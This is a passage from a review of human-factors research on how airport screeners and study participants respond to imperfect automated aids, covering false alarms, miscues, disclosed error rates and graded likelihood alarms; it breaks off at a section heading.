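Screeners missed more knives in both groups with miscues than in the group with false alarms only. Huegli and colleagues report a difference of about 8%. If they mean percentage points, each screener missed two or three more of the 32 knives on average. Detection of guns, which are larger and more uniform in shape, fell less. Screeners in every group found at least 90% of the bombs, so miscues did not make them worse at finding the items the system was designed to detect.

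The average probably understates the effect of a miscue, because many of the knives were in bags without one. If all the extra misses occurred in bags with miscues, the miss rate for those bags rose by about 16 percentage points in the group with miscues only. It rose by about 32 points in the group with both errors, where only eight of the 32 knives were in such bags. The researchers offer a plausible reason for the worse performance with both errors. When every wrong alarm is a miscue, screeners can learn that a frame around a harmless object means they should look for something else, but they can't rely on this when some of the wrongly flagged bags are harmless.

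The most likely explanation is that the red frame draws the screener's attention to a harmless object, and the screener recognises it as harmless and stops searching too soon. Earlier research on visual search found that people who have dealt with one object often miss another, especially if it looks different. Response times did not differ significantly between the groups, so the screeners were not just working faster. They may have spent time on the marked object that they would otherwise have spent on the rest of the bag, which eye tracking could test.

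In such a case, the machine's false positive for explosives causes the screener's false negative for a knife. The alarm is wrong about the marked object, but the bag does need a search. If screeners sent every flagged bag to be searched, their colleagues might find the knife by luck. However, the researchers counted a knife as missed if the screener rejected the bag but marked something else.

Miscues would affect a much smaller share of knives at an airport than in the experiment. If bags with knives set off wrong alarms as often as harmless bags do, a false alarm rate of 7% means that 7% of knives are in bags with a miscue. Based on the estimates above, screeners would then miss one or two more of every 100 knives, and three to six more at a false alarm rate of 20%. However, each miscue could do more harm at an airport, because prohibited items are rarer there and screeners are less likely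 to expect one. The effect was also much larger in an earlier study cited by Huegli and colleagues, in which students missed most knives when the system marked the wrong place. Those students worked with black-and-white images, though, and colour makes prohibited items easier to find.

### Trust ratings and actual behaviour

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) suggests that asking screeners how far they trust the system would reveal little about any cry-wolf effect. The researchers compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students who had no screening experience. Everyone looked for guns and knives in grey X-ray images. Half of each group could switch on an aid that never missed an item, but a quarter of its alarms were false. The researchers told them only that the aid might sometimes fail.

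The aid made the students better at finding weapons but made no measurable difference to the screeners, who were much better to begin with. Both groups gave it similar trust ratings, yet the screeners followed 76% of its alarms and the students only 58%. The 76% excludes three screeners who never switched the aid on. Students who trusted the aid more also followed it more often, but the screeners showed no such link.

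The researchers think experience helped the screeners estimate the aid's reliability, since they followed 76% of its alarms and almost exactly that share were correct. But someone who recognised every gun and knife would also follow about 75% of the alarms, even with no opinion of the aid. The students may have followed fewer alarms as much because they failed to recognise some weapons as because they lacked confidence in the aid.

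The miscue experiment found a similar gap between ratings and behaviour. Average trust was about 3 on a 1-to-7 scale in all three groups, but screeners in the miscues-only group were less likely than the others to follow wrong alarms. An airport would learn more about whether screeners are ignoring alarms by counting how many alarms on planted test images they dismiss than by asking them to rate their trust.

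### What happens when explosives are rarer

Prohibited items were far more common in these experiments than at airports. In the experiment with three detection systems, roughly one image in 12 contained explosives, and others contained guns or knives. In the miscue experiment, 24% of the images contained a prohibited item, and in the study of students and screeners, 50% did. At airports, the figure is about 2 to 4%, even counting the images that threat image projection inserts. Researchers need many targets to get reliable statistics from a session of an hour or two, but having so many also makes alarms much more believable.

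At a base rate of 1%, the standard system's PPV would be about 4%, and screeners who continued to match their response rate to the PPV would follow about one alarm in 25. Neither experiment with professional screeners and explosives alarms tested a PPV near that low. The closest evidence comes from the students in the simulated chemical plant, who followed about 16% of alarms when 10% were correct and they could not check them.

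Other differences might make airport screeners more careful. They know that a missed bomb could kill people, whereas mistakes in the simulator had no such consequences. The experiments show that screeners can ignore a large share of correct alarms, but the share at a real checkpoint could be higher or lower than half.

### Instructions for alarms that are usually false

Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond if the PPV is below 0.5. CASRA specifies that screeners should send every flagged bag to a trace test or manual search. Automating this decision could achieve the same result by removing the screener's choice. In either case, screeners should examine the images, because the system does not look for guns or knives and misses some bombs that a person can recognise.

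Ignoring alarms for explosives becomes sensible only at a PPV far below 0.5, but people may start to ignore them at a PPV close to 0.5. The students in the chemical plant followed nearly all alarms at a PPV of 0.7 but many fewer at 0.5.

In practice, the advice would apply to almost every explosives detection system. At a base rate of 1%, a system with a hit rate of 86% would need a false alarm rate below 0.9% to reach a PPV of 0.5. CASRA expects computed tomography scanners to bring false alarm rates below 5%, perhaps soon, but a rate of 5% would still give a PPV of only about 15%. With better machines, screeners will deal with fewer false alarms, but most alarms will still be false.

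Whether an airport can follow the advice depends on how many bags it would have to search. CASRA considers searching 5% of bags feasible without extra staff, but 20% impractical. An airport may therefore do better with a system that has a lower hit rate but few false alarms. If staff search every bag that system flags, they find 60 of 100 bags with bare explosives and also search 5% of harmless bags. The standard system flags 86 of the 100, but if screeners ignore half of its correct alarms, staff search only about 43 of them.

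For miscues, Huegli and colleagues also recommend searching every flagged bag. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34*, a newsletter about the same experiment, instead advises telling screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm. Inspecting the image would take less time than a search, but the experiment did not test this advice. The screeners in the experiment missed the extra knives even though the researchers had told them that an alarm could mark the wrong place.

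## Telling people in advance how the machine fails

Warning screeners that alarms can mark the wrong place did not stop them from missing knives, perhaps because the warning was too general. Airports could also tell screeners how the system works, why it raises false alarms or how often it is wrong. Researchers have tested each kind of information, mostly on students in simulated tasks.

### An aid described as new and unproven

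In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2014), Madhavan had 40 students play airline luggage screeners. Each judged 400 X-ray images, 20% of which contained a knife. Each image appeared for four seconds, followed by a text message with an automated aid's verdict. The student then decided whether there had been a knife and immediately learned the right answer. The aid was right 70% of the time for half the images and 90% for the other half, but nobody told the students this.

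One group learned only that an automated aid would help them. The other also read how the aid worked and came about, and learned that it was too new to have established its credibility.

Despite having been told how the aid fails, the informed group trusted it more than the uninformed group did, with an average rating of 6.90 against 5.59. They also agreed with it more often. When the 70% aid reported no knife, informed students accepted this 74% of the time and uninformed students 63%, but there was no such difference with the 90% aid. When the aid reported a knife, informed students agreed 62% of the time and uninformed students 55%. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07), although Madhavan treats it as significant.

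Madhavan suggests that background information gave the students a sense of control and concludes that it led to more appropriate use of the aid. That conclusion is hard to judge, because the study reports how often students agreed with the aid but not how many knives they found, and people can agree too much as well as too little.

If the aid erred equally often on bags with and without a knife, about 37% of its knife reports would be right at 70% reliability and about 69% at 90%. Someone who recognised every knife would therefore agree with 53% of these reports on average. The uninformed students were close to that at 55%, while the informed students agreed with 62%. When the aid reported no knife, the informed students' extra agreement was an improvement, since about 90% of those reports would be right even at 70% reliability. The information may simply have made students more willing to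 accept whatever the aid reported.

The set-up also encouraged agreement with the machine, because the image had disappeared by the time the verdict appeared. But at a checkpoint, a screener can look again at the object in the red frame.

### Explaining why false alarms happen

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2020), in *Some cues are more equal than others*, tested the effect of explaining the machine's mistakes to the people using it. They gave 120 psychology students 256 grey X-ray images of cabin bags, half of which contained a gun or knife. An aid either put a red frame around a suspicious object or reported that there was no target. All the students read that the aid might sometimes be wrong, but not how often.

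The researchers divided the students into eight groups of 15, which covered every combination of three conditions:

- **Rationale:** half the students also read that the software may mistake a harmless object for a prohibited one because the two look similar.
- **Reliability:** the aid was right about either 72% or 91% of the images.
- **Plausibility:** the false alarms marked either objects shaped like a weapon or objects that looked nothing like one, such as a plastic box.

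The rationale made no measurable difference to how well students detected weapons, but it slowed them down. Students who had read it took 1.59 seconds to respond to a bag with a weapon, compared with 1.37 seconds for those who had not. With the less reliable aid, they took 4.50 seconds instead of 3.54 to respond to a harmless bag. That difference would add nearly two and a half minutes of viewing time per hour on a lane that screens 150 harmless bags an hour. The only benefit was a lower workload rating in one difficult condition, where the aid was less reliable and its false alarms were implausible.

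The plausibility of the false alarms mattered more. Students' sensitivity (d′) was 2.57 when the false alarms marked obviously harmless objects and 2.14 when they marked objects that resembled weapons. Sensitivity differed less between the 91% aid (2.48) and the 72% aid (2.23). The reported averages imply that students rejected roughly 7% of harmless bags when false alarms were implausible and 19% when they were plausible. They found about the same share of weapons in both cases, 87% and 90%.

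A warning about lookalikes should have helped most when the false alarms marked lookalikes, but the researchers found no sign of this, probably because the warning explained the error without helping anyone recognise it. A student who knows that software can mistake a pen for a knife still has to work out whether the object in the frame is a pen. Chavaillaz and colleagues recommend testing longer, interactive training with examples of false alarms and feedback. They also point out that if better software makes only plausible mistakes, people will find its false alarms harder to reject.

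After the test, the students underestimated how often the aid had been right, by about 20 percentage points for the 91% aid and about 10 for the 72% aid, so they thought the two were much closer in accuracy than they were. The rationale did not correct this. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, also found that people use diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful. If people underestimate good systems, telling them the accuracy figure might help more than an explanation.

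### Three ways to state the same error rates

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) used a drone surveillance task with 60 students to compare three of the ways to express how often a machine is wrong.

In each ten-second trial, students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, which represented controlling the drones' flight. They also had to report whether any of four photographs from the drones showed a person, which counted as a threat. They could not see the circle and the photographs at the same time. An automated detector called out "Danger" if it found a threat and otherwise stayed silent. Students could earn up to ten points per trial for tracking and up to five for detection.

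Everyone completed 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one. The researchers gave each group different figures:

| Figures the group received | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability (share of all verdicts that are right) | 74% | 90% |
| Predictive values (share of alarms that are right; share of silences that are right) | 54%; 92% | 78%; 97% |
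| Hit rate and correct rejection rate (share of threats that set off an alarm; share of harmless cases that do not) | 87%; 69% | 93%; 89% |

The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cases without an alarm in which the machine is right. Before starting, students had to work through an example, calculating the type of figure they would be shown, until they got it right. The figures then stayed on screen throughout the experiment.

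| Detector and figures | Silences accepted unchecked | Alarms reported unchecked | Detection accuracy | Total score per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable, overall reliability | 47% | 32% | 84% | 10.58 |
| Less reliable, predictive values | 84% | 18% | 86% | 10.97 |
| Less reliable, hit and correct rejection rates | 38% | 33% | 85% | 9.93 |
| More reliable, overall reliability | 80% | 58% | 90% | 12.15 |
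| More reliable, predictive values | 91% | 48% | 91% | 12.22 |
| More reliable, hit and correct rejection rates | 60% | 55% | 90% | 11.38 |

Students who knew the predictive values were more likely than the other two groups to accept the detector's result without checking when it gave no alarm. They and the students who knew the overall reliability also earned higher total scores than those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. Neither detection accuracy nor the response to alarms differed significantly between the groups. The higher scores came from better tracking, because students who checked less often when there was no alarm had more time to track the circle.

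### Why a hit rate answers the wrong question

The hit rate is the chance of an alarm when there is a threat, but an operator who hears an alarm needs to know the chance that there is a threat, which is the PPV. With the less reliable detector, 15 of the 50 trials contained a threat. The detector gave an alarm in 13 of those 15, a hit rate of 87%, and in 11 of the other 35. So 13 of its 24 alarms were right, a PPV of 54%. It was silent in 26 trials and right in 24 of them, an NPV of 92%.

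This calculation uses the fact that 30% of the trials contained a threat, but Du and colleagues did not tell the students this base rate. Anyone who knew only the hit and correct rejection rates had to guess it or learn it from experience. The same detector would have very different predictive values at other base rates:

| Base rate | Alarms that are right (PPV) | Silences that are right (NPV) | Overall reliability |
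|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 84% | 78% |
| 30% (as in the experiment) | 54% | 92% | 74% |
| 10% | 23% | 98% | 70% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 69% |

People who confuse the two kinds of figure may also trust the wrong verdicts. A student who mistook the hit rate for the chance that an alarm was right, and the correct rejection rate for the chance that a silence was right, would think that 87% of alarms and 69% of silences were right. The true figures were 54% and 92%, so the student would check silences more than alarms, even though alarms needed more checking.

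The students' behaviour is consistent with this confusion. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation from the same university, reanalysed the data by comparing the first and second halves of each block. With the less reliable detector, six of the 20 students who knew the hit and correct rejection rates consistently checked the photographs when the detector was silent in the first half, and 11 did in the second. Only one of the 20 who knew the predictive values did so in the second half.

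Those checks were a poor use of time. About 8% of the less reliable detector's silences were wrong, so checking one could gain at most 0.4 points on average. Checking an alarm could gain up to 2.3 points, because 46% of the alarms were wrong. Du and colleagues think the students checked alarms too often, and suggest that operators accept silences about as often as silences are right. But this is probability matching, which makes no more sense for silences than for alarms.

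Professionals make the same mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which doctors gave a test's hit rate when asked for its PPV, the share of positive results that are right. In the paper's example of breast cancer screening, the test detects 80% of cancers but has a PPV of only about 7%. One proposed remedy is to give counts, such as "13 of 24 alarms were right", which psychologists call natural frequencies. These counts already include the base rate.

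Telling people an aid's overall reliability seems to have worked fairly well in Du and colleagues' study because threats were common. It would mislead people at an airport, where threats are rare. Du and colleagues calculate that if 1% of bags contain a threat, and an aid correctly judges 95% of bags with threats and 95% of bags without them, only 16% of its alarms are right.

### Function, cause and frequency

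Madhavan told participants what the aid did and how new it was, which made them agree with it more often. Chavaillaz and colleagues explained why their aid made errors, which only slowed participants down. Du and colleagues gave accurate figures for how often the aid erred, which improved participants' scores. These results are compatible because each study disclosed something different. Someone who knows that software confuses pens with knives, for example, still doesn't know whether this causes one alarm in a hundred or nearly all of them.

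The comparison groups also knew different things:

| Study | What the comparison group knew | What the other participants knew | Difference in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madhavan | An aid would help | How it worked, and that it was new and unproven | More agreement with the aid; detection not reported |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues | The aid could be wrong | Why it gave false alarms | Slower decisions; similar detection |
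| Du and colleagues | Hit and correct rejection rates | Predictive values or overall reliability | Better tracking; similar detection |

All the students in the baggage study that tested the rationale knew the aid could fail, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding an explanation, not whether the basic warning helped. Du and colleagues had no group without figures, so their experiment shows which figures work better, but not whether any are better than none.

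Du and colleagues came closest to disclosing a margin of error, in the sense of long-run error rates. Calling an aid unproven suggests a margin of error without giving its size. Participants in the experiments were never told how uncertain the figures themselves were. That uncertainty would matter with a real system tested on a limited number of bags.

### Error figures compared with no figures

Some earlier experiments did include people who received no figures. Du and colleagues report that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) asked participants to use an imperfect identification aid to tell friendly soldiers from hostile ones. Those who knew the PPV relied on the aid more appropriately than those who did not. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants something close to a hit rate and found no sign of a benefit, but their comparison group came from an earlier study.

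Schuler later added a group without figures to the drone task. The experiment had 78 participants, 26 in each group, and ran for 100 trials, half of which contained a threat. The detector was right 67% of the time when it gave an alarm and 75% of the time when it did not. One group received these predictive values as percentages, another received them as frequencies, and the third received no figures.

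The figures made no significant difference to total scores, or to how often people followed alarms or accepted silences without checking. In the last 25 trials, the average total was 276 points without figures, 280 with percentages and 284 with frequencies. Schuler thinks participants with figures adapted slightly faster. In the first 25 trials, those with frequencies accepted 48% of silences unchecked, compared with 28% for those without figures, but the overall difference between the groups could be due to chance. The comparison is also weaker because the group without figures came from an earlier experiment in the dissertation.

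The figures probably helped so little for two reasons. First, the detector's alarms and silences were almost equally trustworthy, so participants had little reason to treat them differently. The difference in trustworthiness was much larger for the less reliable detector used by Du and colleagues. Second, participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, so those without figures could work out for themselves how good the detector was.

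Screeners hardly ever find out when a real item has been missed, so telling them how often the system misses items may be more useful than it was in the experiment.

A single overall figure may still do little good. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge from details such as age, education and occupation whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Some worked alone, some saw only an AI system's suggestions, and some also learned in advance that the suggestions were right 80% of the time. People who worked alone were right in 78.0% of cases, those who saw only the suggestions in 79.0%, and those who also knew the 80% figure in 79.6%. None of these differences was significant. Anyone who followed every suggestion would have scored 80%.

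The 80% figure did raise the odds that people followed an AI suggestion, by about 31%. The increase was similar for right and wrong suggestions, although the increase for wrong ones could be due to chance. This is unsurprising, since the figure was the same for every case. People could use it to judge how far to trust the system in general, but not when to overrule it. Participants who saw the AI's confidence in each suggestion did better, at 82.5%.

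### Detailed briefings for real screeners

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online. In *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening* (October 2025), Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi reported a study of 33 airport screeners. They randomly gave the screeners either basic or detailed information about software that detects prohibited items in cabin bags. The screeners then took a knowledge test, explained why the software had been right or wrong about particular X-ray images, and filled in a questionnaire about trust.

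Screeners with detailed information knew more facts about the software, but they were not measurably better at explaining its suggestions and did not trust it more. An airport that checked its training only with a knowledge test might therefore overestimate how well the training had worked. Among screeners given detailed information, those who liked working with technology trusted the software more. Staufer and colleagues suggest that the details may raise trust among such people and lower it among others, and that an average would hide both effects.

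With only 16 or 17 screeners in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, which is a large effect for a short briefing. It measured only knowledge, explanations and trust, so the results don't establish whether detailed information helps screeners find prohibited items. Like Chavaillaz and colleagues, the researchers recommend discussing examples and practising with the software.

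An explanation may work better when it answers a doubt people already have. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an imperfect aid. They had learned that ships should normally turn right, so advice to turn left looked like a mistake. The researchers explained in advance that the aid considered this rule along with safety and efficiency. Students then followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85% in the earlier experiment.

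Ideally, any disclosure would have both effects. But the aid in the earlier experiment had not accounted for the rule, so the improvement may have come partly from different advice. Each student also received only four wrong recommendations. As in most of these studies, the students knew the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

### Turning the findings into a briefing

The best-supported choice for an airport is to give screeners predictive values instead of hit and false alarm rates. For example, the explosives detection system described earlier has a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%. If 1% of images contain explosives, nearly all of them planted for training and testing, its PPV is about 4%, so about one flagged image in 24 would contain explosives, compared with one unflagged image in 567.

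A screener who hears only that 96% of alarms are false may decide to ignore them. The students in the drone task could check an alarm by looking for a person in a photograph, which is much easier than recognising bare explosives in an X-ray image. None of the disclosure experiments tested a PPV this low, so nobody knows whether disclosing it would make screeners more or less careful. It might help to add that a flagged image is about 24 times as likely to contain explosives as an unflagged one and, if it is the airport's policy, that every alarm needs a search.

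The wording can matter even when the figure stays the same. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite an experiment by Lacson, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) in which some participants read that a system was right about 80% of the time and others read that it failed 20% of the time. The first group was less willing to accept the system's output when it indicated that there was no target. The wording did not affect how participants responded to alarms or how well they performed.

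Airports also have to decide which base rate to use. The figure of one correct alarm in 24 includes planted images. For real bombs alone the share would be far smaller, and nobody knows the true base rate. Customs services can calculate the PPV more easily, without a base rate, by dividing the number of finds by the number of flagged bags they have opened.

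## Showing how sure the machine is about each bag

A likelihood alarm replaces the single alarm with several grades, such as "Danger" and "Warning", which reflect the strength of the evidence about each bag. It therefore distinguishes between flagged bags, which an overall error rate does not.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested alarms graded by how sure the machine was, using simulated baggage screening at a subway entrance. The grades made no significant difference when the machine classified 70% or 80% of the images correctly. At 90%, participants did worse with the grades than with an ordinary two-way alarm, and worse than the machine would have done alone.

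### How extra thresholds produce the grades

A two-way alarm compares a bag's score with one threshold, while Zhou's likelihood alarm used three. Scores above the highest threshold produced the message "Danger", and successively lower scores produced "Warning", "Possible safe" and "Safe". The two-way alarm used the middle threshold, so both formats flagged the same images. The likelihood alarm only divided the flagged images into "Danger" and "Warning" and the unflagged images into "Possible safe" and "Safe".

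Zhou calculated how often each message would appear in 100 images, 30 of which contained a forbidden item. Each cell below gives the number of images with a forbidden item out of all the images with that message.

| Message | 70% reliable | 80% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way "Danger" | 21 of 42 (50%) | 24 of 38 (63%) | 27 of 34 (79%) |
| Two-way "Safe" | 9 of 58 (16%) | 6 of 62 (10%) | 3 of 66 (5%) |
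| Graded "Danger" | 9 of 13 (69%) | 17 of 22 (77%) | 24 of 27 (89%) |
| Graded "Warning" | 12 of 29 (41%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Graded "Possible safe" | 7 of 35 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Graded "Safe" | 2 of 23 (9%) | 2 of 42 (5%) | 1 of 57 (2%) |

The middle threshold is the score that is equally likely to come from an image with a forbidden item or a harmless one. The counts are consistent with a top threshold at the score three times as likely to come from an image with a forbidden item, and a bottom threshold at the score three times as likely to come from a harmless one. A better machine gives fewer scores between the top and bottom thresholds, so the uncertain messages, "Warning" and "Possible safe", cover 64 of 100 images at 70% reliability but only 16 at 90%.

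The word "Danger" also means something different in each format. With the 70% machine, it is right half the time in the two-way format and 69% of the time in the graded one, because the grades move the weaker alarms to "Warning". Zhou writes that the word conveyed the same information in both formats, which these counts contradict.

### The subway experiment

The participants were graduate students at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They looked for knives, guns, scissors and cutters in coloured X-ray images and had nine seconds for each image. The machine's message appeared at the bottom of the screen, and a red rectangle marked any item it had detected. Each student worked at one level of reliability and judged 100 images with each format. A third format, automated decision, hid the images that the machine classified as safe. Zhou left it out of the performance comparison because participants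 could not judge the hidden images.

With the two-way alarm, participants' sensitivity (d′) exceeded the machine's by about 70%, 41% and 11% at the 70%, 80% and 90% reliability levels, which implies values of roughly 1.8, 2.4 and 2.8. With the likelihood alarm, sensitivity rose between the 70% and 80% levels but fell to 1.87 at the 90% level, below the machine's 2.56. At that level, the machine found 90% of the forbidden items and falsely flagged 10% of the harmless images. Someone with a d′ of 1.87 who made both errors equally often would find about 83% and falsely flag about 17%.

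Neither the format nor the reliability had a significant effect on d′ overall, but the effect of the format depended on the reliability (F(2, 15) = 7.05, p = .007). The formats differed significantly only at 90% reliability (F(1, 15) = 12.86, p = .003). Response times did not differ significantly.

Zhou concludes that a likelihood alarm suits a less reliable machine, and a two-way alarm or automated decision suits a more reliable one. The advice for more reliable machines has some support, at least for the two-way alarm, but the advice for less reliable machines rests mainly on what participants said. Those with the 70% machine wanted more information, even if it took longer to use, and rated the likelihood alarm highest for competence, faith and perceived reliability. Neither the differences in ratings nor the difference in performance was significant.

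### Possible reasons for the drop at 90%

Zhou suggests that the extra messages add little when the machine is nearly always right, and that their ambiguity causes stress and confusion. But confusion about the uncertain messages can't be the whole explanation. A participant who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" message from the 90% machine and guessed at random on the other 16 images would still have reached a d′ of about 2.4. To average 1.87, participants must either have done much worse than chance on those 16 images or have overruled many of the "Danger" and "Safe" messages too.

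Participants may have relied mostly on their own eyes. Zhou estimates that most of them would have had a d′ of about 2 without help, which is close to the result with the likelihood alarm. The experiment had no block without the machine, so this is a guess. If it is right, the 70% gain over the least reliable machine is less impressive, because participants' d′ of about 1.8 was slightly below what they could have achieved alone.

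People often fail to get the most out of a good machine, whatever the format. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give a formula for the best result that a person and a machine could reach together if they erred independently and the machine shared its full score:

d′ (together) = √(d′ (person)² + d′ (machine)²).

For a person with a d′ of 2 and Zhou's 90% machine, the result is about 3.3. People usually fall far short of this standard. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants looked for knives in X-ray images with a two-way aid that was right 93% of the time. They performed about as well as if they had deferred to the aid at random half the time. If Zhou's participants had performed that way with the 90% machine, they would have reached about 2.3,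 which is also below the machine alone. They reached 2.8 with the two-way alarm, which is unusually good, so part of the gap between the formats may come from that result.

The sample was also very small. Zhou recruited 21 students and analysed 18 datasets, six at each level of reliability, so one or two unusual people could shift an average considerably. Each student saw only 30 forbidden items per format, so one extra miss lowered that student's hit rate by more than three percentage points. The comparison of formats is stronger than the comparison of reliability levels because each student used both formats.

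Zhou explains only one of the three exclusions. That participant was less accurate than the machine, which Zhou took as a sign that he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. But the main finding is that participants with the likelihood alarm did worse on average than the 90% machine, so excluding people for scoring below the machine could remove those who show the effect.

Every participant learned the machine's reliability on arrival and read an explanation of each format before using it. The experiment therefore compares ways of presenting a verdict to people who already know the overall error rate. It can't show whether knowing that rate helps screeners do better.

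### Grades compared with a stricter threshold

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms in 1988, in the hope that people who ignored many alarms because most were false would still follow the strongest ones. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. After each alert, the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container, and they couldn't check whether the alert was true. As in Zhou's experiment, 30% of the cases were real. All three alarm systems had a d′ of 1.7 and gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. After a practice session, the researchers told the students how often each kind of alert was right.

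| System | Alerts that were right | Alerts that students followed |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of alert | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two kinds | Red 88%, yellow 29% | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow |
| Three kinds | Red 88%, amber 50%, yellow 18% | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow |

The students made fewer wrong decisions with each additional grade. All of the improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and misses did not fall significantly. In the system with three kinds of alert, the yellow warnings covered about six of the 30 faulty containers, and the students ignored nearly all of them. Ignoring these warnings made sense in the experiment, where students lost two points for either a miss or a needless repair. At an airport, where a miss is far worse, staff could come to treat a weak grade as a reason to ignore a bag they should search.

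Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students had simplified the system by treating red and amber as an alarm and yellow as no alarm. If so, a two-way alarm with a strict threshold would work just as well. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) compared these two systems with a two-way alarm with a loose threshold. Both helped people separate real problems from false ones better than the loose alarm did. The strict alarm also led to the fewest misses, even though the system itself missed more, probably because people followed more of its alarms.

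The chemical plant students had no information except the alert, so a more informative alert was almost bound to help them. Screeners also have the image. When participants could judge the evidence for themselves, Bartlett and McCarley found no clear benefit from extra detail. In their 2017 experiments, participants decided whether a pattern of dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, helped by an aid that was right 93% of the time. Participants did about equally well whether the aid gave only a verdict or also showed the strength of the evidence. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that gave raw values, likelihood ratios, confidence ratings or confidence expressed in words. Performance was again similar in every format and well below the ideal.

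### Shading the image by confidence

A system can shade each part of an image according to the machine's confidence, instead of attaching a word to the whole image. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) compared this "soft" highlighting with "hard" highlighting, which draws a box around every place where confidence is above a threshold. In one experiment, 90 people searched grey satellite images for a McDonald's restaurant. A neural network had examined each image. Soft highlighting coloured likely places a stronger red, and hard highlighting drew red boxes, usually about six per image.

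Participants found 70.7% of the restaurants with soft highlighting, 62.8% with boxes and 43.9% with no help. Soft highlighting also did better than boxes for restaurants that the network gave a confidence below 0.5. Those places got no box but could still get some colour, which might make miscues less harmful. But participants took an average of 11.3 seconds to give up on images without a restaurant when they had soft highlighting, compared with 9.6 seconds with boxes. At an airport, where nearly every bag is harmless, this would slow the whole queue.

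In that experiment, a buzzer sounded after every wrong click and participants could try again. When the researchers removed this feedback in another experiment with 90 people, soft highlighting's advantage over boxes shrank. Participants found 34% of the restaurants with soft highlighting, 29% with boxes and 18% without help. Estimates of d′ from everyone's combined answers were 2.70, 2.49 and 1.90, respectively. The difference in individual d′ between soft highlighting and boxes could be due to chance (p = .057).

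Zhou's grades and Kneusel and Mozer's shading also served different purposes. Zhou's machine marked suspicious items with the same red rectangle in both formats, so the grades added information only about whether to trust the machine's verdict. The shading helped people decide where to look first. The participants in the satellite experiments had no professional experience of the task, and experts might benefit less.

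### Confidence scores in face matching

Deciding whether two photographs show the same person resembles image-based screening, because a person can check the machine's opinion by eye. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, recruited 320 people online to judge 30 pairs each. Participants answered "No", "Probably not", "Probably yes" or "Yes". Most then saw a machine's suggestion on the same scale, with a similarity score, and could change their answer. The researchers did not tell them how accurate the machine was.

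The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the suggestion. Each figure is an average for 20 people.

| Machine accuracy | Normal pairs: before, after | Hard pairs: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71%, 80% | 58%, 65% |
| 50% | 69%, 66% | 55%, 56% |
| 5% | 64%, 61% | 54%, 38% |

On the normal pairs, participants mostly resisted the bad machines' suggestions. On the hard pairs, the worst machine lowered their accuracy by 16 percentage points, more than twice as much as the best one raised it. Participants who judged hard pairs also rated good and bad machines as about equally useful. If screeners react the same way, they will find it hardest to recognise a bad suggestion about bare explosives, where they most need the machine's help.

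Participants could not have used the confidence scores to spot the machine's errors. The researchers created those errors by subtracting the original similarity score from 1, so a score of 0.95 became 0.05 and a "Yes" became an equally confident "No". People would have a better chance of spotting a real machine's errors if it were less confident when wrong.

In another part of the experiment, the machine's accuracy fell from 95% to 50% and then to 5%. On normal pairs, participants who did not know about the change lost four percentage points by following suggestions. Those who were notified each time a different machine took over lost one point, although they were not told whether the new machine was better or worse. With 20 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the gap between the groups may have had little to do with the notice.

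Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used a real face-matching program that was right about 93% of the time. In their first experiment, 94 people worked with this same program under three descriptions of its accuracy: 95%, 70% and unknown. People did better with the program than without it when its accuracy was described as 95% or unknown. When it was described as 70%, the improvement was not quite significant (p = .056). Results did not differ significantly between the three descriptions, so the false 70% figure did limited harm and the nearly correct 95% figure brought no clear benefit.

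In the third experiment, 75 participants saw only "match" or "mismatch" for half of the pairs, and also a similarity rating in per cent for the other half. The rating improved performance by only 1.13% and made people more certain of their answers. It helped when the program was right but not when it was wrong. On average, people still did 29.2% worse when the program was wrong than when it was right.

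Most of the program's wrong answers had ratings close to the cut-off between a match and a mismatch, so the program was more likely to be wrong when a rating was near the cut-off. Participants may have missed this because the cut-off was at 60% similarity. The program would classify a pair rated 55% as a mismatch, but someone who read the rating as a probability would think a match was slightly more likely. Kokje and colleagues suggest that it might work better to send people only the cases where the program's answer is uncertain.

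### When a stated 80% is wrong

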